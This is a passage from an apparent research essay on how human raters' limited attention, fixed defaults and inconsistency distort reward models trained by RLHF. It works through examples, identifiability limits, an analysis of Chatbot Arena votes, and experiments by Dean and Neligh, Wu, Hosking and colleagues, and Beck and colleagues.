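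They prove that a reward model's excess loss exactly equals the information lost by treating different responses as the same plus the error from fitting one score to inconsistent preferences. On datasets of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, this excess loss was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. Since the result depends only on the pooled choice probabilities, it should also hold when uneven attention causes the preference cycles. A larger reward model could then match the raters' choices more closely, but there would still be no consistent ranking for it to learn.

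### A wrong ranking without any cycle

Cycles at least give a developer some sign that the model doesn't fit. Inattention can also mislead a reward model that fits perfectly.

Suppose that the deliberative reward is R* = v + 2h. Here v is a quality that raters see at once, such as clear writing, and h is one that takes effort to check, such as whether the cited studies support the claims. Raters give v its full weight but give h only a fifth of the weight it deserves. Their log odds for any pair are then the difference between the two answers in

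v + 0.4h.

Since this is a single number for each answer, every cycle sums to zero. With enough data, the reward model learns v + 0.4h.

Suppose answer A has v = 2 and h = 0, and answer B has v = 1 and h = 1. B is better, 3 to 2, but the reward model scores A higher, 2 to 1.4. Raters prefer A about 65% of the time, but if they gave h its full weight, they would prefer B 73% of the time. More data from the same raters won't correct the error. Testing the reward model on fresh comparisons from them won't reveal it either, because the model already predicts their choices as well as any model could.

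The learned score puts a pair in the wrong order when one answer's advantage in v is between 0.4 and 2 times the other's advantage in h. How often this happens depends on the correlation between v and h. If they are normally distributed with equal variance and are uncorrelated, the score gets 23% of pairs wrong. With a correlation of 0.8, this falls to 8%, because clear writing is then a good guide to sound evidence. With a correlation of −0.8, it rises to 54%, which is worse than chance. The raters and the learned formula are the same in all three cases, so a reward model that works well on one collection of answers may fail on another.

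In Xing's theory, the raters in this example have a default that a score can represent. Suppose β is the same for every pair and each answer carries a fixed bonus b, so that the default for a pair is the difference between the two bonuses. Every cycle then sums to zero, and the reward model learns βR* + b. In the example, β = 0.2 and b = 0.8v, since 0.2(v + 2h) + 0.8v = v + 0.4h. The raters attend to the whole reward at a fifth of full strength and add a default in favor of what they can see. (Taking β = 1 and b = −1.6h gives the same choices, so we can't tell from the choices which description is right.) Xing mentions preferences for familiar formats or concise answers as such defaults. A default reverses the ranking of a pair when the difference in bonuses outweighs the attended reward gap. For A and B, the bonuses favor A by 0.8, and the attended gap favors B by only 0.2.

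A rationally inattentive rater would probably not keep the weight on h fixed at one fifth. When one answer is much better written, the rater has less reason to check the evidence, so h would get less weight in that pair than in a pair with equally clear answers. Real data could therefore combine the error in this example with some cyclic energy. For language models, I think the error without cycles matters more, because raters could neglect the same quality in every pair, even if no answer appears twice.

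### How much damage a wrong rater model can do

Research on how a wrong model of human behavior can distort the inferred reward has also been done, mostly in inverse reinforcement learning. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various biases and compared a learner that knew the bias with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption harmed reward inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one of the paper's grid worlds, a shortsighted person walks to one reward without seeing another, and the Boltzmann learner infers that the unseen reward can't be much larger than the chosen one. A reward model makes a similar mistake when raters overlook a hidden quality and it treats this as evidence that the quality is worth little.

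Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model of the person can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes, but with a bias toward exactly the actions in the data, which makes those actions the most likely. The squared error in the inferred reward parameters is then more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues consider such a bias unlikely in practice.

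Hong and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most 2/c times the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's actual and assumed behavior. Halving this divergence halves the bound. The result requires that a single reward fits the data best, and that both the actual and the assumed behavior are strongly log-concave, meaning that the log probability of every choice, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downward by at least a fixed amount c. Hong and colleagues illustrate this condition with a person who prefers chocolate to vanilla, and who should never switch to vanilla because the reward for chocolate goes up. They also describe a simple navigation task that violates the condition.

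Their experiments fit the encouraging result. In grid worlds and a moon-landing game, they simulated people who were shortsighted, misjudged the physics or were still learning. The inferred reward was more accurate when the model of the human was more accurate. They then recorded 10 people playing the landing game. These players often crashed because they misjudged gravity, and the inferred reward improved steadily as the assumed model came closer to how they played.

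The two-quality example does not meet the condition for the bound. When h is the same for both answers in a pair, changing the weight on h does not change the choice probability, so the log probability is flat in that direction. This matters most when hidden differences are rare. If h differs in only one pair in a thousand, the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly in the other 999, and its average error is tiny. The reward model still learns a weight of 0.4 instead of 2, because only the rare pairs contain information about that weight.

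*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound for comparisons, but for a different mistake. Raters compare parts of an AI system's behavior, and their beliefs about how well it will act afterward affect their choices. A rater who expects a car to drive perfectly may prefer a short road along a cliff to a longer, safer one, and a policy trained on that choice may drive off the edge. The bound on the policy's loss in performance depends on the size of the mismatch between the rater's beliefs and the ideal ones. In the paper's human study, simple interventions that changed people's beliefs about the system also changed their preferences.

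Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the ordinary distance between reward functions, which doesn't reflect how those functions rank policies. Multiplying a reward function by ten moves it far from the original without changing its ranking of policies, while a very small reward function is close to its negative, which reverses the ranking. They also call strong log-concavity an opaque condition and point out that Hong and colleagues leave open whether it usually holds.

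The error in a learned reward can be measured as its distance from the true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1 that ignores the rewards' scale and equals 0 only if both rank all policies the same way. By this measure, no continuous model of behavior, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee an error below the maximum of 1 if the person's behavior deviates from the model even slightly. Two rewards can favor opposite policies so weakly that they lead to almost the same behavior, and a slight deviation is then enough to make the learner infer the wrong one. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

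When the difference between two answers is hard to notice, a rater's default can also reverse the preference, because low attention leaves only a weak preference for the better answer. With a reward gap of 4 and β = 0.05, the log odds in favor of the better answer are 0.2. A default of 0.3 toward the worse answer would shift an otherwise even vote only to 57 to 43, but it outweighs the 0.2, so the reward model prefers the worse answer.

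## Can preference data reveal which kind of error raters made?

A near-even vote can come from a small difference in value or from a large one that most raters missed. The vote gives only one number for the pair, the log odds, which in Xing's channel depends on three unknowns: the reward gap, the attention multiplier and the default.

Economists faced the same problem decades ago. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, quotes a 1960 paper by Block and Marschak about a man who sometimes picks one object and sometimes another. He may have difficulty perceiving how the objects differ, or he may know exactly how they differ and like them almost equally. Block and Marschak called the two causes perceptibility and desirability. They wanted to separate them to predict what people would do if one changed and the other stayed the same. Caplin argues that economists can't separate them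 with choices alone and need to collect new kinds of data.

### Three unknowns and one number

Suppose 73% of raters prefer A to B, so the log odds are 1. Each row of the table gives a reward gap, an attention multiplier and a default that together produce exactly this vote.

| Reward gap, A minus B | Attention β | Default η | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | A is better, and raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula |
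| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | A is far better, but raters notice little of the difference |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | The answers are equally good, and A makes the better first impression |
| −2 | 1 | 3 | B is better, but A's first impression outweighs the difference |

More votes would measure the log odds more precisely, but all four rows would still fit.

Xing proves that this ambiguity exists for any finite set of answers. For any rewards and any nonnegative attention multipliers, the channel reproduces every choice probability exactly if the default for each pair is the actual log odds minus βΔ. Rewards that rank the answers in reverse order therefore fit as well as the true ones. A larger reward model can't resolve this, because the votes have the same probabilities under every explanation. A Bayesian prior can favor one explanation, but the votes provide no evidence for it over the others.

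If raters have no defaults, the majority winner of each pair must have the higher reward, but a suitable β can account for a gap of any size. A developer who could rule out defaults could therefore recover the ranking from the majorities, though not the sizes of the gaps. In the earlier three-answer example, where the Bradley-Terry fit put the second-best answer first, the majorities would give the right order. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no rewards can explain the votes unless raters have a default. Consistent majorities don't rule out defaults, though, because raters who all favor polished answers can produce them too.

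The same limit applies to a developer who already has roughly the right values and only wants to refine them. Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine a parameter. For one comparison, the Fisher information matrix of the three unknowns has rank one, so the vote gives information about only one combination of them, η + βΔ. For the same η, a gap of 2 at β = 0.5 and a gap of 2.5 at β = 0.4 give the same probability, so no number of votes on that pair can distinguish them.

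### How much one vote can tell a developer

In the Bradley-Terry model, a vote is most informative about the gap in value between two answers when raters split evenly, because a small change in the gap then changes the probability most. This reasoning assumes β = 1. A rater with β = 0 and no default chooses each answer with equal probability whatever its value, so the vote is maximally unpredictable but carries no information about the gap.

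Xing measures the difference with mutual information. When β is small, one vote provides about

½ σ(η)(1 − σ(η)) β² Var(Δ)

units of information about the gap, where Var(Δ) is the variance of the gap before anyone votes. Suppose that the gap is equally likely to be 2 or −2 and raters have no default. At β = 1, one vote provides 0.33 units, about half of the 0.69 needed to settle which answer is better. At β = 0.1, it provides only 0.005. Across many such pairs, the votes for the first and second answer split 50 to 50 in both cases. A developer who collects extra votes wherever raters disagree may therefore spend the most on the pairs that raters understand least.

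With weak attention, finding the better answer takes many votes. Suppose that there is no default and that one answer is better by δ, but we don't know which. Xing proves that any method with an error rate of at most α needs at least

4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

votes. At β = 1 and a gap of 4, a single vote is right 98% of the time. At β = 0.05 and the same gap, an error rate of 5% takes at least 81 votes. This is only a lower bound, and a simple majority vote would need about 270. But that number also grows in proportion to 1/(β²δ²), so the bound has the right order of magnitude.

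Halving β quadruples the number of votes needed for a reliable verdict. If raters can double β by spending less than four times as long on each comparison, the developer can reach that verdict in fewer total hours by collecting fewer, more careful votes. These figures assume no default. If a default outweighs the attended gap, extra votes make a wrong majority more likely.

A similar bound applies to choosing among many possible reward functions, even if the developer uses earlier votes to pick each new pair. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely candidates, and no two of them differ by more than 2 on any gap. By Xing's bound, the developer needs at least 6 votes at β = 1, and at least 553 at β = 0.1, to find the right one at least half the time.

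### A search for cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing tested for the cycles that uneven attention can cause, using 57,477 votes on 64 language models from Chatbot Arena. The test requires many votes on the same pair, so Xing compared models rather than their individual answers. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the votes, kept pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes, and used the largest group of models connected by those pairs. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 decisive votes. Scores for 32 models have 31 independent differences, so the log odds for the 74 pairs could depart from those predicted by the scores in 43 independent ways.

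Some cyclic energy appears by chance even if every voter follows the Bradley-Terry formula. To find out how much, Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model and simulated 2,000 new sets of votes from it, with the same number of votes on each pair. On average, cyclic energy made up 2.5% of the total in the simulated votes, and it exceeded 3.5% in one set in twenty. In the real votes it was 4.2%, which would be unusual if one score per model explained the votes (p = 0.008). A likelihood-ratio test gave nearly the same p-value (0.007).

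The misfit is small, with the best scores losing 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. More than half of that loss is probably sampling noise, and Xing's corrected estimate is about 0.0013 bits. No single loop of three models stands out, so the evidence comes from the total across loops. Xing's theory predicts a loss of 0.0038 bits from the amount of cyclic energy, which is close to the measured figure. That agreement supports the mathematical approximation but is not evidence about why the cycles occur.

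The result depends on how ties are counted. If each tie counts as half a win for both models, the p-value on the same pairs rises to 0.06, and the excess is no longer significant when Xing also includes pairs with few decisive votes. Xing suggests that many uninformative votes dilute the pattern. People may also have noticed least when they voted for a tie, so dropping ties could remove some of the inattention that the test is meant to detect. The excess remains significant if the minimum number of decisive votes per pair is 50 or 200 instead of 100 (p = 0.046 and 0.008).

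Cycles can also appear when everyone pays full attention. Xing points out that the votes pool different prompts and different people. Suppose that half of the prompts are about coding, where models A, B and C deserve scores of 2, 0 and −2, and that the three are equally good on the other half. Every voter follows the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1. In the pooled votes, A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 69%, and A beats C 74%. The log odds from A to B to C and back to A sum to about 0.55 instead of zero. The Arena result is therefore evidence against giving each model a single score, and inattention is one of several possible explanations.

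Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, find cycles among NBA basketball teams, whose results come from games rather than raters. Their tests are mainly for comparisons that record the size of a difference, such as a winning margin, and detect only the cyclic part of the average differences. If the compared pairs contain no loop, the scores fit the averages exactly and the tests can't detect anything.

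The test is seriously limited because ordinary preference data rarely contain loops of answers. Even with plenty of loops, it would miss raters who give too little weight to the same hidden quality in every pair, because their choices follow a single wrong score.

### Response times and gaze

A rater's behavior during a comparison may provide information that the vote doesn't. Xing reanalyzed an experiment by Tavares and colleagues in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap is known. It ranged from −3 to 3 in whole steps.

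When the gap is known, β is the slope of the log odds of a correct choice against the gap. The pooled slope was 1.14, but individual slopes ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. At a gap of one step, the least sensitive person would be right about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. The slopes don't show whether these differences are due to effort or eyesight. If people who differ this much rate different pairs, β will vary between pairs, and the pooled votes can contain cycles.

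A single choice gave 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was, because the design was symmetric and people chose each side equally often at every gap size. Response time gave 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, so at least 29 response times would be needed for one full bit. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest.

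Gaze behaved somewhat like a default. At a given gap in quality, looking at one bar a second longer than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, almost as large as the increase for one step in quality. Xing cautions that people may look longer at a bar because they are already leaning toward it.

The task differs greatly from rating AI answers. Both bars are fully visible, so a comparison is difficult only when the bars are close, whereas an AI answer can contain a false claim that takes ten minutes to check. The experiment shows that response time can indicate closeness, but it doesn't test whether response time can distinguish a close pair from one with a hidden flaw.

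In theory, preference data could sometimes reveal which kind of error raters made. A rater who decides not to check the answers will probably respond quickly, as would one who sees an obvious difference. If raters respond quickly and split evenly, inattention is more likely than a real tie that they examined carefully. But if nearly all of them quickly pick the polished answer, neither the votes nor the response times show whether that answer is excellent or has a flaw that nobody looked for. This ambiguity also matters for proposed training methods that use response times.

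### Known answers and varied stakes

The experimenters could measure β in the bar experiment because they knew the right answer. Caplin recommends collecting more data of this kind, which records how often people choose each option in each known state of the world. Psychologists have done so since 1834, when Ernst Weber varied which hand held the heavier of two weights and asked people which hand it was in. A developer could do the same by planting flaws in some answers and recording how often raters still choose those answers.

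The rater described earlier misses 88% of the flaws in polished answers at λ = 1. A developer who knows which answers are flawed would find flaws in 9% of the polished answers this rater picks and 67% of those the rater rejects.

Caplin describes a condition called "no improving action switches" that can be applied to such figures. Someone who uses their information well can't gain by replacing every choice of one option with the other. Suppose a sound polished answer is better than the plain one by 1, and a flawed polished answer is worse than the plain one by an unknown amount. That amount must be at least 0.5, or the rater would do better by always picking the polished answer, and at most about 10, or they would do better by always picking the plain one. The true value in the example is 2, so the range is wide even with complete knowledge of the flaws.

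Assuming that effort is proportional to the reduction in entropy narrows the possibilities considerably. The default must then equal the log odds that the rater picks the polished answer overall, which are 4.0. Subtracting this from the log odds in the two cases leaves 1 when the polished answer is sound and −2 when it is flawed. The developer learns that the rater loses twice as much by picking a flawed polished answer as they gain by picking a sound one, but can measure these amounts only in units of λ. This inference also requires the rater to know how common flaws are.

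To measure the effort itself, a researcher can change what is at stake. Caplin, Csaba and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics*, compare attention to the output of a firm. A firm produces more until the next unit costs as much as it sells for. Similarly, a person who earns a prize for each correct choice becomes more accurate until the next gain in accuracy takes as much effort as it is worth. Accuracy at each prize level therefore reveals the marginal cost of attention, and adding up the marginal costs gives the total:

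cost at prize π = π·U(π) − ∫₀^π U(t) dt,

where U(π) is the share of correct choices at prize π. If that share follows the logistic curve, it is 88% at a prize of 2, and the formula gives 1.76 − 1.43 = 0.33. This equals the mutual information at λ = 1, as it should. The formula doesn't assume entropy, only that people balance effort against reward and that the effort needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the prize.

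Caplin and colleagues tried the method on 814 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each display showed 24 polygons, and the worker decided whether more of them had seven sides or nine. A correct choice added between 0 and 32 percentage points to the chance of winning $10. About half of the workers finished the 40 rounds in under five minutes and did no better than guessing at any incentive level. The other 402 beat chance even with no incentive and generally did better as the incentive rose. As a group, they passed all 24 checks for improving switches. The researchers chose the five-minute cutoff from the data, but their findings were similar with cutoffs of 1, 2 and 12 minutes.

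Among these 402 workers, the cost inferred from choices correlated at 0.88 with median response time across the combinations of prize and difficulty. Slower choices went with more effort here, but with smaller gaps in the bar experiment. A slow vote could therefore mean that the answers are close or that the rater checked them carefully, and a developer needs other information to tell which.

Another approach is to make the relevant information easier to get and see whether people's choices change. Caplin and colleagues cite a study of school choice by Hastings and Weinstein, in which low-income parents seemed to care less about academic results than richer parents did. When the parents were given the schools' test scores directly, significantly more of them chose schools with higher scores. At least part of the apparent difference in priorities was therefore due to the effort of finding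 the scores. An analyst who took the original choices at face value would have underestimated how much these parents valued academic results.

### When the data give only a range

Most real datasets cover only a few prize levels, so the cost formula gives bounds instead of a single number. If a researcher sees 73% accuracy at a prize of 1 and 88% at a prize of 2, and assumes nothing else about the curve, the cost of reaching 88% could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.53. Data from more prize levels would narrow the range.

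The range is wider still if the rewards are also unknown. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) gives a method for inferring both rewards and information costs from the choices of a rationally inattentive agent. The analyst knows the true state for each choice and sees enough choices to calculate exact probabilities, but doesn't see what the agent observed. The agent must act in at least two environments with different rewards but the same prior and information cost function, because any information cost fits choices from only one environment.

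The method checks whether any rewards and costs satisfy two sets of inequalities. The first is the rule about improving switches. The second, "no improving attention cycles", requires that the agent couldn't gain overall by swapping its ways of checking between environments. If no rewards and costs satisfy both, the agent isn't rationally inattentive in this sense. If some do, the method returns all of them, and they explain the data equally well. Rewards that are the same for every choice always satisfy the inequalities, so the analyst has to exclude them or fix some of the payoffs beforehand.

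Information costs may be recoverable only as a ranking. *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (2019) ranks them using estimated rewards, and derives numerical bounds when one attention strategy is known to have zero information cost. For example, suppose a rater looks up citations in medical answers, where the lookup raises the expected payoff by 0.5, but not in answers about films, where the lookup would raise it by 0.1. If skipping the lookup takes no effort, the information cost of the lookup must be between 0.1 and 0.5.

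Methods that rely on known states need someone who already knows which answer is better. A developer who plants invented studies can measure how often raters miss them and how much a bonus would help. Those estimates apply to other flaws only if raters find those flaws as hard to detect as invented studies and expect them as often. If the developer doesn't know about a flaw, they have no right answer to compare the votes with.

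## Do human raters miss what is costly to check?

Economists can test the attention model more directly than AI developers can, because in a laboratory they know the right answer, set the reward for finding it and control how often each answer is right. Dean and Neligh (2017), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, describe four such experiments with students in New York. In most of them, a student saw a screen of red and blue balls and chose between options whose payoffs depended on how many balls were red. Students had no time limit, so one who found counting effortless could have been right every time.

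### Laboratory tests

In one experiment, 52 students had to decide which of two possible numbers of red balls they were shown. A correct choice earned between 5 and 95 points, and each point added one percentage point to the chance of winning a prize. Average accuracy rose from 67% at 5 points to 75% at 95. The conditions on action switches and attention cycles don't assume entropy, and 81% of the students showed no significant violation of either. Some students guessed at every reward level, some were nearly perfect even for 5 points, and others improved as the reward rose.

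The entropy version of the theory does much worse. It predicts that the log odds of a correct choice are proportional to the reward. Students were right 67% of the time at 5 points, which corresponds to log odds of 0.7. At 95 points the log odds should be 19 times as large and almost every choice should be right, but the students still got one in four wrong. Averaging over students with different attention costs could produce some of this shortfall, but Dean and Neligh also find it within individual students. In 221 comparisons of one student's accuracy at two reward levels, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the entropy model predicts in 66 cases and significantly faster in 8.

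The Boltzmann formula with a fixed β fails here in the same way. The reward for a correct choice is the reward gap Δ between the two options, and increasing it nineteenfold lowered the error rate only from 33% to 25%. People can therefore make many mistakes even at a very large gap if they find it hard to tell which option is better. For developers, this also means that higher pay is likely to improve raters' accuracy less than the formula σ(Δ/λ) implies.

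Another experiment counts against every model in which people choose by value plus random noise, including the Bradley-Terry model. These models rule out Matějka and McKay's prediction that adding a new option can make an existing one more popular. Dean and Neligh tested the prediction with 28 students, who chose between a safe option and one that paid more on some screens than on others. On the screens where the second option paid more, students picked it 28% of the time without a third option and 56% of the time with one. This is hard to explain without assuming that people decide how closely to look.

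The experiment most similar to judging a polished answer with a hidden flaw varied how common each case was. Its 54 students knew the odds and earned $10 for a correct choice. The table shows how often they picked the usually correct option when it was wrong.

| How often the usual option is right | Share who pick it when it is wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 29% |
| 60% | 38% |
| 75% | 40% |
| 85% | 51% |

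Students missed exceptions more often when exceptions were rarer, as the theory predicts. But they were less willing to stop looking altogether than the entropy model implies. Suppose a student picks the right option 70% of the time at even odds. According to the model, this student should pick the usual option every time when it is right in 75% of cases, because looking is no longer worth the effort. Only 27% to 35% of the students who should have stopped looking by this rule did so, depending on the odds, and up to 13% of those who should have kept looking stopped. Raters who never check are therefore probably less common than the entropy model suggests.

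The last experiment confirmed that entropy is a poor measure of effort when people judge by eye. Students made more mistakes when the number of red balls was close to the cutoff, although the payoffs were the same. Other students looked for the most frequent letter in a grid and reported whether it came before or after a certain point in the alphabet. Their accuracy didn't depend on how close the letter was to that point, which fits the entropy model.

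### Overconfidence

The theory so far assumes that people know how much they don't know. Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner (2026), in *Overprecision and (Ir)rational Inattention*, add people who think their beliefs are more accurate than they are. In their model, a person starts with an estimate and then sees new information. The best weight to give the new information is

v/(v + s) − λ/(2φv),

or zero if this is negative. Here v is how uncertain the person feels about the first estimate (its variance), s is the variance of the noise in the new information, λ is the information cost and φ is how much accuracy matters to the person. An overconfident person uses a v that is too small, which lowers the first term and makes the second term, the loss from effort, larger.

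With s = 4, φ = 2 and λ = 1, a person whose true v is 4 should give the new information a weight of 0.44, but gives it only 0.21 if they believe v is 2. If the stakes are so high that effort no longer matters, these weights rise to 0.50 and 0.33, so the overconfident person still gives the information too little weight.

They tested the model on 1,200 people in Germany, who estimated the average age of the people in historical photographs and said how far off they expected to be. For a photograph of a 1927 physics conference, participants were off by 11 years on average but expected to be off by 5. In the second half of the experiment, they saw the ages of 15 people in each picture and could revise their estimates. They gave this information a weight of about 0.60. Scattering 85 irrelevant words among the ages lowered the weight to about 0.46. Telling people they had been overconfident raised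 the weight by about 0.07.

Both effects support the model. In their preregistered analysis, Bosch-Rosa and colleagues found no sign of the third prediction, that effort matters more to overconfident people. They found it only in a later exploratory analysis. They also gave everyone the information, so the experiment measures how much people use evidence, not whether they look for it. Still, a rater who is sure an answer is correct has little reason to look anything up, and a bonus for accuracy may not change that.

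### How closely do raters read AI answers?

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recruited 50 raters on Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Each rater compared 20 pairs of short AI answers and then explained some of the choices. For four pairs, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the rater's choice. Raters failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 raters reported none. One rater had chosen an account of how the planet Venus came to be associated with the devil. After the swap, the rater praised the other answer, a muddled sentence calling Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

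A swap counted as noticed only if the rater wrote that the answer shown was not the one they had chosen. Some raters didn't mention the swap but gave reasons that fit their original choice, and 40% showed some awareness of the swaps during or after the task. The 91% therefore measures how often raters did not object, and may overstate how often they were completely unaware.

The experiment is good evidence of shallow engagement. It doesn't show that raters make more errors when answers are harder to check, because Wu did not vary how hard the swaps were to notice. It also doesn't show that any vote was wrong, since each swap came after the vote. A rationally inattentive rater could miss a swap because there is no reason to remember an answer after choosing, but so could a rater who barely read either answer. The votes matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with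 the 50% expected from coin tosses.

Raters can also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same material more than once. In PRISM, one person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is, one person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of 281 comparisons of prompts with the same meaning.

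The less consistent half of the annotators in PluriHarms rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They write in their abstract that removing these annotators moves mean ratings by over 13 points, but in the analysis this figure is the difference between the two halves. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, dropping one would move the overall mean by about half as much. Part of the difference between the halves may be a ceiling effect, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

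They conclude that inattention does not fully explain their findings, because inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and depends on wording and content. This is good evidence against the view that some annotators are careless, but weaker evidence against rational inattention, which predicts that raters will pass easy checks and miss things that take more effort. The greeting is better evidence against rational inattention, because there was nothing in it to look up. Of 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different ratings to identical material, they attribute 25 to the lack of any real opinion.

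### Which errors do raters miss?

A better test uses errors that the researcher knows about. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures on companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Participants were told that an AI system had taken the figures from tables, but the researchers had written them and planted several kinds of error. Participants caught 82% of the misspelled numbers and about 77% of the numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the rules for what counts as a valid figure.

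A wrong figure is equally wrong whatever kind of error produced it, so a model with one noise level for all comparisons would predict the same detection rate for every kind. The actual rates differ so much that a majority vote would raise detection of misspelled numbers and lower detection of rule violations. If five participants checked each figure independently at these rates, the majority would catch 96% of the misspelled numbers and 18% of the rule violations.

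Low effort does not seem to be the main reason participants missed rule violations. The rules were at the bottom of every screen. For one company, the suggested figure was correct, but seeing this required understanding two ways of counting emissions from electricity. Participants who didn't check would probably have accepted the figure, yet only 21% did. Most of the others had presumably looked at the table and misapplied the rules. These errors are systematic and concentrated in difficult cases, as the attention model predicts, but many seem to come from misunderstanding rather than inattention.

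Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of paid raters mark whether language models' answers contained particular kinds of error, and another group rate the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusals, which are obvious at a glance, lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors, which take effort to check, lowered it much less. The raters were paying attention, since over 97% of the time they gave a lower rating to an answer that belonged to a different question.

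The researchers then told the models to answer cautiously or assertively, without showing these instructions to the raters. They also checked 300 answers for each kind of error themselves. The raters found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers than for cautious ones. Assertive answers also received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68.

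This is close to the polished-answer example, with a confident tone in place of polish. But in this experiment, the raters thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers counted fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter. The raters' prior about tone was therefore wrong for these answers, although it may have been reasonable for confident writing in general. They also missed a useful cue, since answers in complex language contained fewer errors. The researchers' count is only an estimate of the truth, because they knew what they were testing.

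### Pay, time and expertise

If raters miss errors because checking isn't worth the effort, they should find more when accuracy pays better. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference, but this was a weak test because the average participant could expect to earn about 7 pence from it, on top of £1.95 for the task. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have been doing their best. Earlier studies of crowd workers found mixed results on whether performance pay helps, and higher fixed pay doesn't reliably improve labels.

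The experiment also varied the effort of reporting an error, separately from the effort of finding it. Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they called a figure wrong. They flagged fewer figures, which in Xing's formula is a default in favor of accepting the suggestion. These participants accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy did not fall. A form that asks raters to justify only one of the two possible verdicts could create the same default.

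Under the attention model, raters should also learn from experience when to be suspicious. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half, but this had no clear effect on how they judged the remaining seven. Their general attitude to AI, measured a week earlier in a seemingly unrelated survey, mattered more. People who disliked AI and automation caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Participants seem to have relied on the level of suspicion they started with, though ten tables without feedback may be too few for anyone to learn much.

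Evidence on whether spending more time makes raters more accurate is mixed. In the same study, the raw correlation between time spent and accuracy was close to zero, but slower participants caught more errors once the analysis adjusted for demographics and attitudes. *Counting on Consensus*, a 2026 review of how researchers measure agreement between annotators, cites studies in which strict limits on viewing time lowered performance. It also warns against paying the same amount for every item when some take much longer than others. A rater who spends ten minutes checking a citation then earns less per hour than one who trusts it, so flat pay discourages the checks that take longest.

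Hosking and colleagues compared paid raters with researchers, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of expertise, because the researchers probably knew more about the models' mistakes and also took more care. Hosking and colleagues think that training raters and paying them for accuracy could reduce the problem, but they didn't test this.

The raters who marked factual errors were told to judge factuality in absolute terms, regardless of the question. They still marked answers as less factual when the answers belonged to a different question. A general impression that the answer was bad seems to have affected their judgment of its facts. Because the raters who gave overall scores could use whatever criteria they thought important, the low weight they gave to factual errors could mean that they missed the errors, or that they noticed them and cared more about something else.

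### Telling attention from its rivals

A rater who prefers an answer with a false claim may have found the claim too much trouble to check. The same choice could reflect a different taste, unclear instructions, a lack of expertise or a fixed bias. The table shows the result to expect under each explanation if a researcher repeats the comparison with one change.

| Explanation | Tell the rater about the flaw | Give more time and pay for accuracy | Spell out the criterion |
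|---|---|---|---|
| Costly attention | Vote changes | Vote often changes | Vote stays |
| Different taste | Vote stays | Vote stays | Vote stays if the criterion is personal preference |
| Unclear instructions | Vote may stay | Vote stays | Vote changes |
| Lack of expertise | Vote changes | Vote stays | Vote stays |
| Fixed bias | Vote may stay | Vote stays | Vote stays |

Telling raters about the flaw is the simplest way to find out whether they missed it or didn't mind it. The school-choice study did much the same by giving parents the test scores. If a rater knows that an answer cites an invented study and still prefers it because it is more fun to read, they aren't mistaken about their own preference. The developer may want raters to use a different criterion, but getting them to pay more attention won't make them use it.

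To test whether unclear instructions cause disagreement, researchers can look at pairs of answers in which nothing is hidden from the annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. These annotators disagree even about two short answers that they have all read carefully. Each may also answer consistently, in which case asking the same question twice won't reveal the problem. If an explicit definition brings them into agreement without giving them new facts about the answers, the unclear instructions caused the disagreement.

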